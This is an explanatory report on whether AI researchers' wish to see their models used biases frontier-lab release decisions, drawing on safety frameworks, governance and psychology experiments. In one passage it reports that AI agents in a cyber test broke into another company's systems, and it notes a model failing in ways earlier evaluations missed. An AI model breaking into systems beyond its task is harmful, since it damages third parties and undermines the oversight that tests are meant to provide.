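# Builder identity and the pull toward deployment in frontier AI research teams

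## What are builder identity and the pull toward deployment?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Sometimes a team at one of these companies finishes a model it believes is valuable, then learns that it may not be released. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, the company gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Some of the people who built it may well have been relieved, while others may have felt that they had made something remarkable that hardly anyone would get to use.

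Builder identity means seeing oneself mainly as a maker of working systems and counting their use as success. It is a descriptive label, and no established psychological scale measures it. The pull toward deployment is the pressure to release a system that comes from its builders' wish to see their work used, rather than from revenue, rivalry or orders. Psychologists have a related and older idea called psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not one legally owns it. A team may feel this way about a model it made, even though the company owns it. What builders do when they are disappointed, and whether it changes what a company releases, is an open question.

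People who make things want to see them used. A stronger hypothesis, and one worth testing, is that this desire changes release decisions that money and competition alone would not have changed.

### Other reasons to want a release

At least five other motives can make a researcher argue for release, and the arguments sound much the same in a meeting. One can tell the motives apart by asking what would satisfy each.

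A researcher who is curious about whether a training method works has the answer once the model runs, and loses little from a ban on release except the chance to see how strangers use it. Researchers need an audience to get scientific credit, but they can reach one through a paper or published test results, even if the lab never sells the model. Making money usually requires sales, but an employee with shares gains as much from a colleague's product as from their own, so someone motivated by money should not much mind which model is released.

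The wish to beat rivals is a less straightforward motive, because it can also lead labs to keep systems secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere about AI systems that could help build better AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear forecast of what labs would do with such systems, half expected labs to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The most common argument for release, raised in 10, was that labs need revenue and investors.

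That leaves the sincere belief that the product will do good, which is the hardest to separate from the wish to see one's work used, since most builders who have the wish presumably hold the belief too. One rough test is to imagine that another lab releases an equally good model a month earlier. A person who cares only about the patients or students it will help should be pleased. A person with a strong builder identity will feel flat. (So will a person who wanted to win, so the test does not isolate builder identity.)

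The main arguments for public release that Field and colleagues drew from their interviews did not include the builders' own wish to see the model in use. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the interviewers asked what companies would do, and people who forecast a company's behaviour tend to think of money and competition first. Some interviewees did mention a culture of boasting about capabilities, which is closer to that wish.

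### From training to general release

A lab's safety framework contains most of its written rules for holding a model back. It is a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. The two most important levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattack, OpenAI commits to not deploying it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

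OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because it went through every stage in the summer of 2026. The first stage is training. On 7 August, with Astra still in development, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had separately stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, after AI agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. (Astra was not involved.) According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

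Researchers have some formal say at this stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that sends its most serious alarms to safety, security and research staff together. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Testing overlaps with training. Staff and outside specialists measure what the model can do and try to get around its safeguards, and the results go to whoever decides whether to deploy it.

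Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins well before the public hears of the model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe labs that increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. A public release exposes a company to complaints when something goes wrong, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that internal use lacks this check. It is also unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers it, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

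Labs have begun to require models to pass tests before this stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. Such tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company once paused staff access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

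Internal deployment complicates the idea of a pull toward release, because colleagues are users too. A builder whose model half the company relies on may already consider it a success. The wish to see work used would then affect the public launch less than early internal access, which the fewest outsiders can observe. This is a guess, but if it's right, a study of public launches alone could miss the decisions that this wish affects most.

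Limited release gives a model only to selected outside users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. General release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public. Astra reached general release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, though OpenAI at first reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual, gated and hosted access as other intermediate options. A decision against general release is therefore often a decision to delay or restrict it. A withheld system is a working model whose developers delayed, restricted or cancelled general release. Astra, Mythos Preview and the chatbot that Google refused to release all qualify.

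Labs also have a safety argument for releasing models. Under iterative deployment, they release successive models to learn about their risks from real use. A builder who wants the model out and an executive who wants the revenue can both make this argument honestly, so it is poor evidence of motive.

### Who can say no

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence on whether a model is safe enough to deploy and makes a recommendation. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told reporters that it can request delays to a release but declined to say whether it had ever had to halt one (Fortune, 2025). In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, calls for ending leadership's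 power to override the advisory group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews a written safety case before general release of a model with dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025).

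Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. The researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Governments also have some part in this. OpenAI promised to test Astra with government agencies, and in August 2026 the White House discussed an evaluation framework with several labs but would not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

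As the companies describe them, none of these procedures gives a model's builders a vote on its release. Builders have influence in less formal ways. At Anthropic, for instance, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report that the chief executive reads, other staff comment on it, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

The extent of such influence depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. Written policies leave room for culture to affect decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as a pause in development. Research on hazardous industries describes two ways a safety culture can weaken. Production pressure is pressure to meet schedules and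 output targets that competes with safety. Normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the process by which a group comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Both can occur among people with no special attachment to what they make, so finding either at a lab would not establish that builder identity was the cause.

### Four ways the wish could reach a decision

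The wish to see a model used could change what builders believe about its risks. This is the most worrying possibility, because people whose judgement has shifted will report a low risk in good faith. It is also hard to demonstrate, since builders who rate their model safer than outsiders do may know it better. Good evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to build something or only inspect it, as psychologists have tried with much simpler products. It could also come from a series of forecasts in which builders were too optimistic about their own models and comparable evaluators were not. If the builders' forecasts were as accurate as anyone else's, that would count against the idea. The failures that OpenAI's tests missed in its long-running model don't settle the question, because wishful testing and ordinary gaps in testing look the same from outside. Researchers'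 willingness to talk about danger doesn't settle it either. Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but a person can believe that about the field and still judge their own model too leniently.

Builders might also judge the risk accurately and still argue for release. The evidence for this would be memos, chat logs, minutes and testimony. A research team that pressed reluctant managers for release would support the hypothesis, especially if it kept changing its reasons for the same request. Evidence that the push began with executives or sales staff, or that the builders asked for more time, would weaken it. Outsiders rarely see such material. Kolter, for example, declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of his committee's proceedings.

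A lab that refuses to release a model may also lose the people who wanted it released, and managers who expect this may approve the release before anyone resigns. A cluster of departures after a refusal would be suggestive. The departures would be better evidence if the people leaving cited the refusal and built the same product elsewhere. A manager's admission that the company released a model to keep its team would be better still. Because researchers also leave for higher pay or a change of subject, these departures should be compared with those from teams whose models were released. If those teams lose people at the same rate, the refusal explains little. The count should also include people who resign because they think a lab releases models too readily.

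The wish to ship could also affect who joins a lab, before any model exists. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often move to frontier labs from academia. This is only suggestive, because just 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed and the sample was not random. Believing that AI will become very powerful is also different from wanting to ship it, and some believers may join because the prospect frightens them. A proper test would question people before they joined and again some years later, and compare them with colleagues who stayed in universities. If recruits already cared more about seeing their work used, selection would be a good explanation. If the gap appeared only after they joined, the lab would be the more likely cause. Selection would be hard to detect in the records of any one decision, because nobody would need to argue for releasing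 a model if everyone already wanted to.

These effects can also work against each other. If the most eager builders quit after a refusal, the lab they leave becomes more cautious and the lab they join becomes less cautious. Anyone who counted only the first lab's releases would conclude that the refusal had worked.

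## Why do people want their work used, and can that bias their judgement of risk?

Psychologists have tested whether building something changes how people judge it, though their subjects made storage boxes and paper frogs. Other researchers have studied why people care what happens to their work after they finish it. Hardly any of these studies measured how people judge danger, so they support some parts of the hypothesis much better than others.

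### Work that somebody keeps

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 male Harvard students to build Bionicles, Lego figures with 40 pieces each. The first figure paid $2.00, each one after that paid 11 cents less, and students chose when to stop. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The students whose figures stayed whole built 10.6 on average. The others built 7.2 and earned almost $3 less. When the researchers paid other people to predict the result, most got the direction right but guessed only about half the true difference. Managers who cancel a project may underestimate the damage to morale in the same way.

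Nobody used the figures in either group, so this is evidence that people dislike seeing their work undone, which isn't quite the same as wanting it used. Another experiment in the paper shows the difference more clearly. In it, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter "s", again for falling pay. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For a second group, the experimenter put each sheet on a pile without looking at it, and for a third, the experimenter shredded it immediately. Students whose sheets were filed completed 9.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for the pile and 6.3 for the shredder. The difference between the pile and the shredder was small enough to be due to chance.

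A model that a lab quietly shelves is probably most like the sheets on the pile, so its builders might be nearly as discouraged as if the company had deleted it. But the filed sheets had no users either. A little recognition was enough to keep those students working, and a lab might be able to satisfy some of its researchers' wish for release in the same way. (The comparison only goes so far, since no student can have hoped that the world would adopt a sheet of letters.)

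Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist, has studied how people work after seeing that their work helps someone. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which some callers at a fundraising organisation met a person who had benefited from the money. Callers in one control group only read a letter, and those in another had no contact. A month later, the callers who had met the beneficiary were working more persistently and raising more money than the control groups. *Employees Without a Cause* (Grant, 2008) reports a similar experiment with about 45 callers. Those who saw the impact of their work then got more pledges and raised more money each week, while the control group's results did not change significantly.

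AI researchers probably get a similar lift when they hear from a doctor or a teacher using their model, but that doesn't show that builder identity is the cause.

 

In a later experiment by Grant and colleagues, contact with beneficiaries made people more persistent because they grew emotionally committed to them. That looks more like a sincere wish to help. The callers' contact was also one-sided, since they met someone the money had helped but nobody their calls had disturbed. Builders are in a similar position before a release. They can meet happy testers, but most of the people the model might harm don't yet know they could be affected.

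### Liking what one has made

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had some of 52 students assemble a flat-packed storage box and the rest inspect a finished one. Each student then bid for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so students had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. Builders bid 78 cents on average, compared with 48 cents for inspectors.

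The gap was proportionally larger for origami. People who had folded a frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while outsiders bid 5 cents for the same object. The outsiders bid an average of 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as the outsiders valued the experts' work.

To test whether the amateurs knew that nobody else would be as fond of their frogs, the researchers had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21, so they expected others to value the cranes about as much as they did. The sample is tiny, but this is the most direct evidence in these experiments that making something changes what people believe about it.

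People also value their work more when they finish it. Students who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Among students who built their set and then took it apart, the gap was only 14 cents, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, students who stopped two steps before finishing a storage box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. If the same is true of AI models, a team's attachment would jump when training ends, shortly before the decision on general release. A lab would then meet less resistance if it set the conditions for release before training ends.

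The 39 participants in that last experiment also said whether they considered themselves "do-it-yourself" people. Finishing the box seemed to raise bids whether or not they did. So people may overvalue their own work even without a builder identity, although a sample this small could easily miss a difference.

### When something feels like "mine"

Mochon, Norton and Ariely propose that people value a box more after assembling it because the finished object shows that they are competent. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, who developed the theory of psychological ownership, argue that people come to feel that a thing is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and putting themselves into it. This feeling meets a need to have an effect on the world, and gives people part of their identity and a sense of having a place. A team that has spent a year choosing a model's training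 data and learning its quirks has had ample opportunity to develop this feeling of ownership.

Feeling that something is yours may matter more than legally owning it. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, argue that when people feel that something is theirs, being without it feels like a loss, so they put a higher price on it. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original finding that people value products more when they assemble them themselves, and identifies psychological ownership as a mechanism behind it.

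But lab employees don't own the models they build, and Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, in *When does construction enhance product value?*, found that ownership can affect whether building something makes people value it more. They had 168 volunteers assemble a science kit, watch someone else assemble it, assemble a different kit or do something unrelated. The volunteers learned whether they owned the kit only afterwards. Owners who had built it valued it at least 56% more than any other group did. Among people who didn't own the kit, building it made no significant difference to how much they valued it. A later experiment with wooden butterflies found the same pattern, but in one with Lego, assembly didn't significantly affect price for owners or non-owners.

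This counts against simply extending the IKEA effect to employees. But the volunteers spent only about six minutes with their kits, so they had little time to develop a feeling of ownership over something they didn't legally own. Many lab staff also hold shares, so they own a small part of the result.

Ownership also affects how people take advice. In two experiments, Baer and Brown (2012), in *Blind in one eye*, found that people who felt an idea was theirs welcomed suggestions that expanded it and resisted suggestions that shrank it. Cuts felt like a loss, which put them in a bad mood and made them less willing to accept the change. People with little stake in an idea accepted cuts more readily than additions, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Let it go!* (2012).

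Safety advice can involve additions or cuts. A reviewer might suggest adding a monitoring system, or removing the model's web access and limiting it to fifty customers. If Baer and Brown's result carries over, an attached team will welcome the monitor and resist the limits, even when the limits would reduce the risk more. Reviewers with no attachment could make the opposite mistake and cut things worth keeping.

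### Wanting a release and underestimating its risk

A builder can be biased towards release by valuing it too much or by underestimating its risk. An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 but causes a loss of 200 if it goes wrong. The lab should release it if the probability of harm times 200 is less than 10, so the highest acceptable risk is 5%. If the true risk is 6%, the expected loss is 12, and the lab should hold the model back.

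An eager builder knows that the risk is 6% but counts an extra 4 for the satisfaction of seeing the model released. This raises the benefit from 10 to 14 and the limit on acceptable risk to 7%, so the builder releases the model. An optimistic builder counts nothing extra but believes the risk is only 4.2%. The expected loss then appears to be 8.4, which is less than the benefit of 10, so this builder releases the model too.

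| | Benefit counted | Risk believed | Expected loss believed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 10 | 6% | 12 | Hold back |
| Eager builder | 14 | 6% | 12 | Release |
| Optimistic builder | 10 | 4.2% | 8.4 | Release |

These builders would be hard to tell apart by their decisions alone. The one who always underestimates the risk by 30% will release at a true risk of up to about 7.1%, and the eager one will release at up to 7%. Asking each for a probability is a better test, provided that the eager builder answers honestly.

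Having the lab give the decision to someone with no attachment to the model solves the problem of the eager builder, whose 6% estimate is accurate. It doesn't help with the optimistic builder, because the new decision-maker will rely on the 4.2% estimate and release the model. That case needs a separate risk estimate from people who didn't build the model. But a separate estimate won't stop an eager builder who still has the final say, since that builder already accepts a 6% risk. A builder with both biases would release the model at a true risk of up to 10%.

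Frontier labs already give executives the final decision on deployment, which is roughly the remedy for builders' eagerness, though executives may be eager for reasons of their own. Builders' optimism is harder to remove because executives depend on technical staff to tell them what a model can do, and the people who know it best are often those who made it.

If the benefit and the loss are both ten times larger, the eager builder's extra 4 raises the limit only from 5% to 5.2%, but the optimistic builder still releases at 7.1%. So misjudged risk is the bigger worry for the most consequential models, unless satisfaction grows along with the stakes.

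Eager builders are biased when they give too much weight to the satisfaction of seeing their work used. That satisfaction is a real benefit, but for a few hundred people it should count for very little next to harm that could reach millions.

Most of the experiments above show eagerness, measured by effort or by what people will pay. Their participants didn't estimate the chance that a product would hurt someone. Norton and colleagues' check with 14 students does concern belief, but it shows people overestimating how much others would like their work. In the example, a builder with this bias would sincerely think the benefit is 14. Baer and Brown's result suggests how optimism about risk could develop, since a team that resists unwelcome suggestions may also stop looking into the problems behind them. Baer and Brown didn't test this inference.

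### Responsibility for a failing choice

Warnings about a model often arrive after a team has committed to it, when the team may be prone to escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a choice as its results get worse. In Barry Staw's 1976 study of this tendency, 240 students acted as a company's financial decision-maker. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. They all then saw how the divisions had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students put the most into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

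Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated Staw's study with 400 people and reproduced only part of the result. After bad results, people who had chosen the division themselves gave it $8.4 million on average, against $7.0 million from people who had inherited the choice. After good results, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Responsibility for a choice therefore still led people to invest more in it. But people invested more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of what Staw found, and even those who had picked the failing division gave most of the new money to the other one.

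Other attempts have also failed to clearly replicate the escalation effect. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 study in which 365 participants showed no escalation and put more money into the more promising project. It records a 2022 replication as mixed.

The surviving effect may also partly reflect people's original opinions rather than self-justification. Those who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one and may have given it extra money for that reason, whereas the others had no say in the choice. Similarly, an AI team that keeps defending its model after a bad test result may be protecting its pride, or it may have had good reasons for its confidence that one bad result shouldn't overturn.

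The kind of investment people have made also matters. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) revisited a 2001 finding that past investments of time influence people less than past investments of money. Researchers mostly put time into a model, while executives and investors put in money. If the finding holds at a lab, sunk costs could distort the judgement of the people in charge more than that of the researchers.

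### From Lego to frontier models

A 30-cent premium on a storage box is weak evidence about how people decide to release a frontier model. The participants were mostly students who had been attached to a harmless object for a few minutes, and they paid for any overvaluation themselves. Much of the harm from a lab overvaluing its model can fall on other people, and no one knows whether this makes builders more careless or more careful.

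Experts also have better information. A research team can run hundreds of tests on a model, while someone judging a paper frog can rely on little but taste. But the team has invested far more, and its members' careers may depend on the result. Norton and colleagues suspect that people also overvalue expensive things they build themselves, such as a brick path at home, but they didn't test this.

Many people build each frontier model, and Norton and colleagues suggest that sharing the work may dilute each person's attachment. This isn't inevitable, however, and *On the emergence of collective psychological ownership in new creative teams*, by Gray, Knight and Baer, examines how one person's idea can come to feel like the whole team's. A lab may have a few leads who feel that a model is theirs and many contributors who care mainly about their own part of it.

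Some escalation research is closer to real workplaces. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, worked with a functioning organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the effect of past mistakes on later escalation depends on whether the manager had stuck with a failing project or dropped a promising one. A lab's history may therefore matter as much as its staff's attachment to the current model.

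None of this replaces a direct comparison of builders' and outsiders' risk forecasts. Surveys of what researchers want can't either, because a person can badly want a release and still predict its risks accurately.

### When pride makes people careful

Pride in one's work can also be a reason to delay its release. Mochon and colleagues propose that a finished product shows its maker is competent. If so, a public failure would make the maker look incompetent. Engineers have opposed the launch of rockets they helped to build. People who feel that something is theirs often want to fix it before anyone else sees it. In Walasek and colleagues' experiment, owners of a model butterfly were hypothetically willing to pay more than non-owners for varnish to improve it.

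Ownership may also make people more considerate. *I Own, So I Help Out* (Jami et al., 2021) proposes that feeling ownership raises people's self-esteem and so makes them more altruistic. Grant's callers became committed to the people they helped, and a researcher with the same commitment to a model's users has more reason to worry about hurting them. None of this work shows that pride improves risk estimates, so the evidence that it makes researchers more careful is about as indirect as the evidence that it makes them less careful.

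The two effects could cancel out. Suppose the eager builder, who adds 4 to the benefit of a release, would also feel personally responsible for any harm and so adds 80 to the loss. The benefit is now 14 and the loss is 280, which puts the limit back at 5%.

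## What do surveys of researchers show?

Surveys reach working researchers, unlike experiments with students and storage boxes. But most surveys of scientists are about pay, publishing or risk, so readers have to infer from the answers whether scientists want to see their work used. The closest parallel to working at a lab that withholds a model comes from other fields, where scientists want to publish their findings and their employers sometimes prefer that they don't.

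### What scientists give up to publish

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the different job offers that the same postdoctoral biologist received. He found that offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even among jobs outside universities. In a hypothetical case, a biologist who turns down $90,000 from a firm that doesn't let her publish and accepts $80,000 from one that does is in effect paying $10,000 a year to publish. Comparing salaries between scientists can hide this tradeoff, because the most able tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

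An average like this can hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for jobs. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up without extra pay. If frontier labs hire similar people, a fair number of their researchers may not much mind when their work stays inside the company.

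Candidates who considered themselves highly able and those from top institutions cared most about publishing. Frontier labs compete for these people, so the average candidate may care less about publishing than the average lab researcher. A lab known for secrecy might also have to pay more to recruit these sought-after candidates.

People also publish for different reasons, some to help their careers and others to advance science. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing opportunities. The scientists' reasons for publishing helped predict how much extra pay they wanted in return for fewer opportunities, even among those who considered publishing equally important. Sauermann and Roach suggest that a scientist who wants recognition from peers may accept patents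 as a substitute, while one who wants open results won't. Similarly, builders who want recognition may be more willing to accept a substitute for deployment than builders who want users.

Some of the life scientists saw publishing as a burden, so a firm could want more publishing than its scientists wanted. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be executives pushing for a launch that the researchers would happily skip.

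### Which motives go with inventions

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) looked at inventions, which are a little closer to use than publications are. It drew on a US government survey in which 1,707 scientists and engineers with PhDs, all at private firms, rated how much seven features of a job mattered to them. Two years later, the same people reported how many patent applications had named them as an inventor in the past five years. The last column of the table compares people one standard deviation apart in their rating of a feature, with other differences held constant.

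| Feature of a job | Average importance (1 to 4) | Patent applications among people who rated it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | 19% more (combined with independence) |
| Independence | 3.56 | 19% more (combined with challenge) |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more |
| Advancement | 3.42 | No clear difference |
| Job security | 3.40 | No clear difference |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | About 11% fewer |
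| Contribution to society | 3.25 | No clear difference |

Of the seven motives, contribution to society is probably the closest to wanting one's work used. It ranked last in importance and did not predict patents. Sauermann and Cohen also did a second count, limited to patents that firms had licensed or turned into a product or process. Challenge, independence and salary again predicted more patents. The simple correlation between contribution to society and this second count was very slightly negative.

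This is weak evidence that inventors don't care about use. An engineer can be delighted that millions of people play a video game without thinking that it contributes to society. Firms also decide which patents to commercialise, and some of the patents in the study predate the ratings. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* did link contribution to society with more novel and influential patents, but only in a measure that combined it with challenge and independence, either of which could explain the link.

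When Sauermann and Cohen compared only people within the same firm, the link between patenting and caring about salary fell by nearly half, while the link between patenting and caring about challenge and independence fell by about a sixth. So something other than money seems to matter to inventors' output. But the non-financial motive with the best evidence is the wish for a hard problem. That is close to curiosity, which a ban on release would frustrate relatively little.

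People who worked longer hours also patented more, but the extra hours did not explain the link between motives and patents. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives may instead affect which projects people choose and how they think about them. If so, a builder who badly wants users could influence a lab long before it decides whether to release anything, by choosing projects that are likely to ship.

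### Who chooses industry

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about the careers they wanted. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about things like publishing, independence and basic research than those who preferred a university. They cared more about salary, access to resources and "downstream" work, which is closer to a finished product. A before-and-after test of who joins would also need to survey people once they had taken jobs, and this study covers only the first half.

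Among the measures in these general surveys, interest in downstream work comes closest to builder identity, and the result supports the idea that companies attract people who already have it. Sauermann and Cohen's data also support this. Over two years, 77% of their scientists gave intellectual challenge the same rating, and whether people patented more or less did not predict any change in their motives. Motives like these seem fairly stable once people are working, although most people had already given challenge the top score and so could not raise it. Differences between firms were also small compared with differences between individuals, so even a lab that attracts eager builders probably employs plenty of people who aren't.

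Access to resources is a rival explanation, and it may matter more in AI than in most fields. Frontier labs have computing power that few universities can afford, so a researcher might join one for the computing power without caring about its products. These labs also do basic research as well as sell products, so joining one is not clearly a choice of industry over science.

### Sharing models in 2019

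AI researchers have a strong custom of openness. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers on how far it should go, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The question was topical because OpenAI had initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

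Respondents saw three randomly chosen parts of a research project and said how openly researchers should share each one. 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of the methods, but only 22% said this about the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share their models, and answers did not differ significantly between industry and academia.

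The 22% doesn't show how many researchers want their own models released, because the question was about a duty that would apply to everyone. A researcher could long to see their own model in use and still think others should be free to keep theirs private. Researchers also share models so that others can check their results, which is a different aim from winning users.

In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. This suggests that most saw no conflict between openness and some check. It doesn't show that they would accept a reviewer's decision to hold back their own paper, and Baer and Brown's experiments on cuts to people's ideas give some reason to doubt that they would.

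All of this data is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent researchers who focus on products. The survey may therefore have missed the people most likely to feel a pull toward deployment.

### Who the users are

AI researchers care a good deal about what happens to their work when the military might use it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed AI professionals at US companies about projects funded by the Department of Defense. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 replies (4%). About 38% of respondents were positive about such work and nearly 40% were neutral.

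Survey respondents found interesting research and the chance to do good the most compelling reasons to take on a Defense Department project. "Cool projects" in the survey report's title is one respondent's answer. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) suggested that for many people the intellectual challenge seemed too good to pass up. But the most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

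Respondents were also more willing to take part if the money funded only basic research, and they preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. Someone who only wanted users would have no reason to prefer basic research, since it is furthest from use. These answers fit better with a concern about doing good, though people also like to appear to have that concern.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger feelings about lethal autonomous weapons, with 31% of respondents saying they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on them. The question was hypothetical, and presumably fewer would follow through. Still, researchers can press a company to stop a project as well as to ship one.

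One of Aiken and colleagues' results looks like a bias towards one's own side. Respondents trusted their own employer and academia most to develop AI in the public interest. Working somewhere may make people trust it, or they may have chosen the employer because they already trusted it, and a single survey can't separate the two. Either way, staff who trust their employer this much may be slow to question its judgement that a model is ready.

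### What papers and conferences reward

Researchers' publications also offer evidence of what they count as success. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They labelled, sentence by sentence, the qualities that each paper's main non-technical sections presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. In 68%, there was no mention of a need in society that the work might meet, and only 4% argued rigorously that it met one. Possible harms went unmentioned in 98%.

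In these papers, researchers showed a lot of interest in making something that works but little in whether anyone uses it. They usually mentioned real-world applications in the introduction and seldom returned to them. A researcher who learned from papers like these might see a record test score as the achievement, even if nobody used the model.

However, researchers write conference papers to please reviewers, so the papers are a poor guide to their private hopes. The lack of discussion of harm is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some authors may have worried about misuse but seen no advantage in using limited space to say so. NeurIPS began requiring statements on the impact of research in 2020, after the last of these papers. The share of papers with at least one company researcher as an author rose from 24% in the earlier group to 55% in the later one.

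Reviewers do reward deployment in "AI for social impact", an area of machine learning where researchers build systems for partners such as charities and governments, for example to help a food-rescue charity assign volunteers. Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that this field treats deployment as the main route to impact. The guidelines for one conference track favour papers that introduce a new method and whose systems are in use or nearly so. Wilder and Zhou accept that conferences publish other work too, but say that a new method in actual use is the clearest way to score well on every criterion.

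They object that the field often treats deployment as the "finish line" without demanding good evidence that the system helped anyone. A partner may need advice on a standard tool, while the researcher needs something novel to deploy. These incentives can also tempt researchers to hand over a system and pay too little attention to what happens next.

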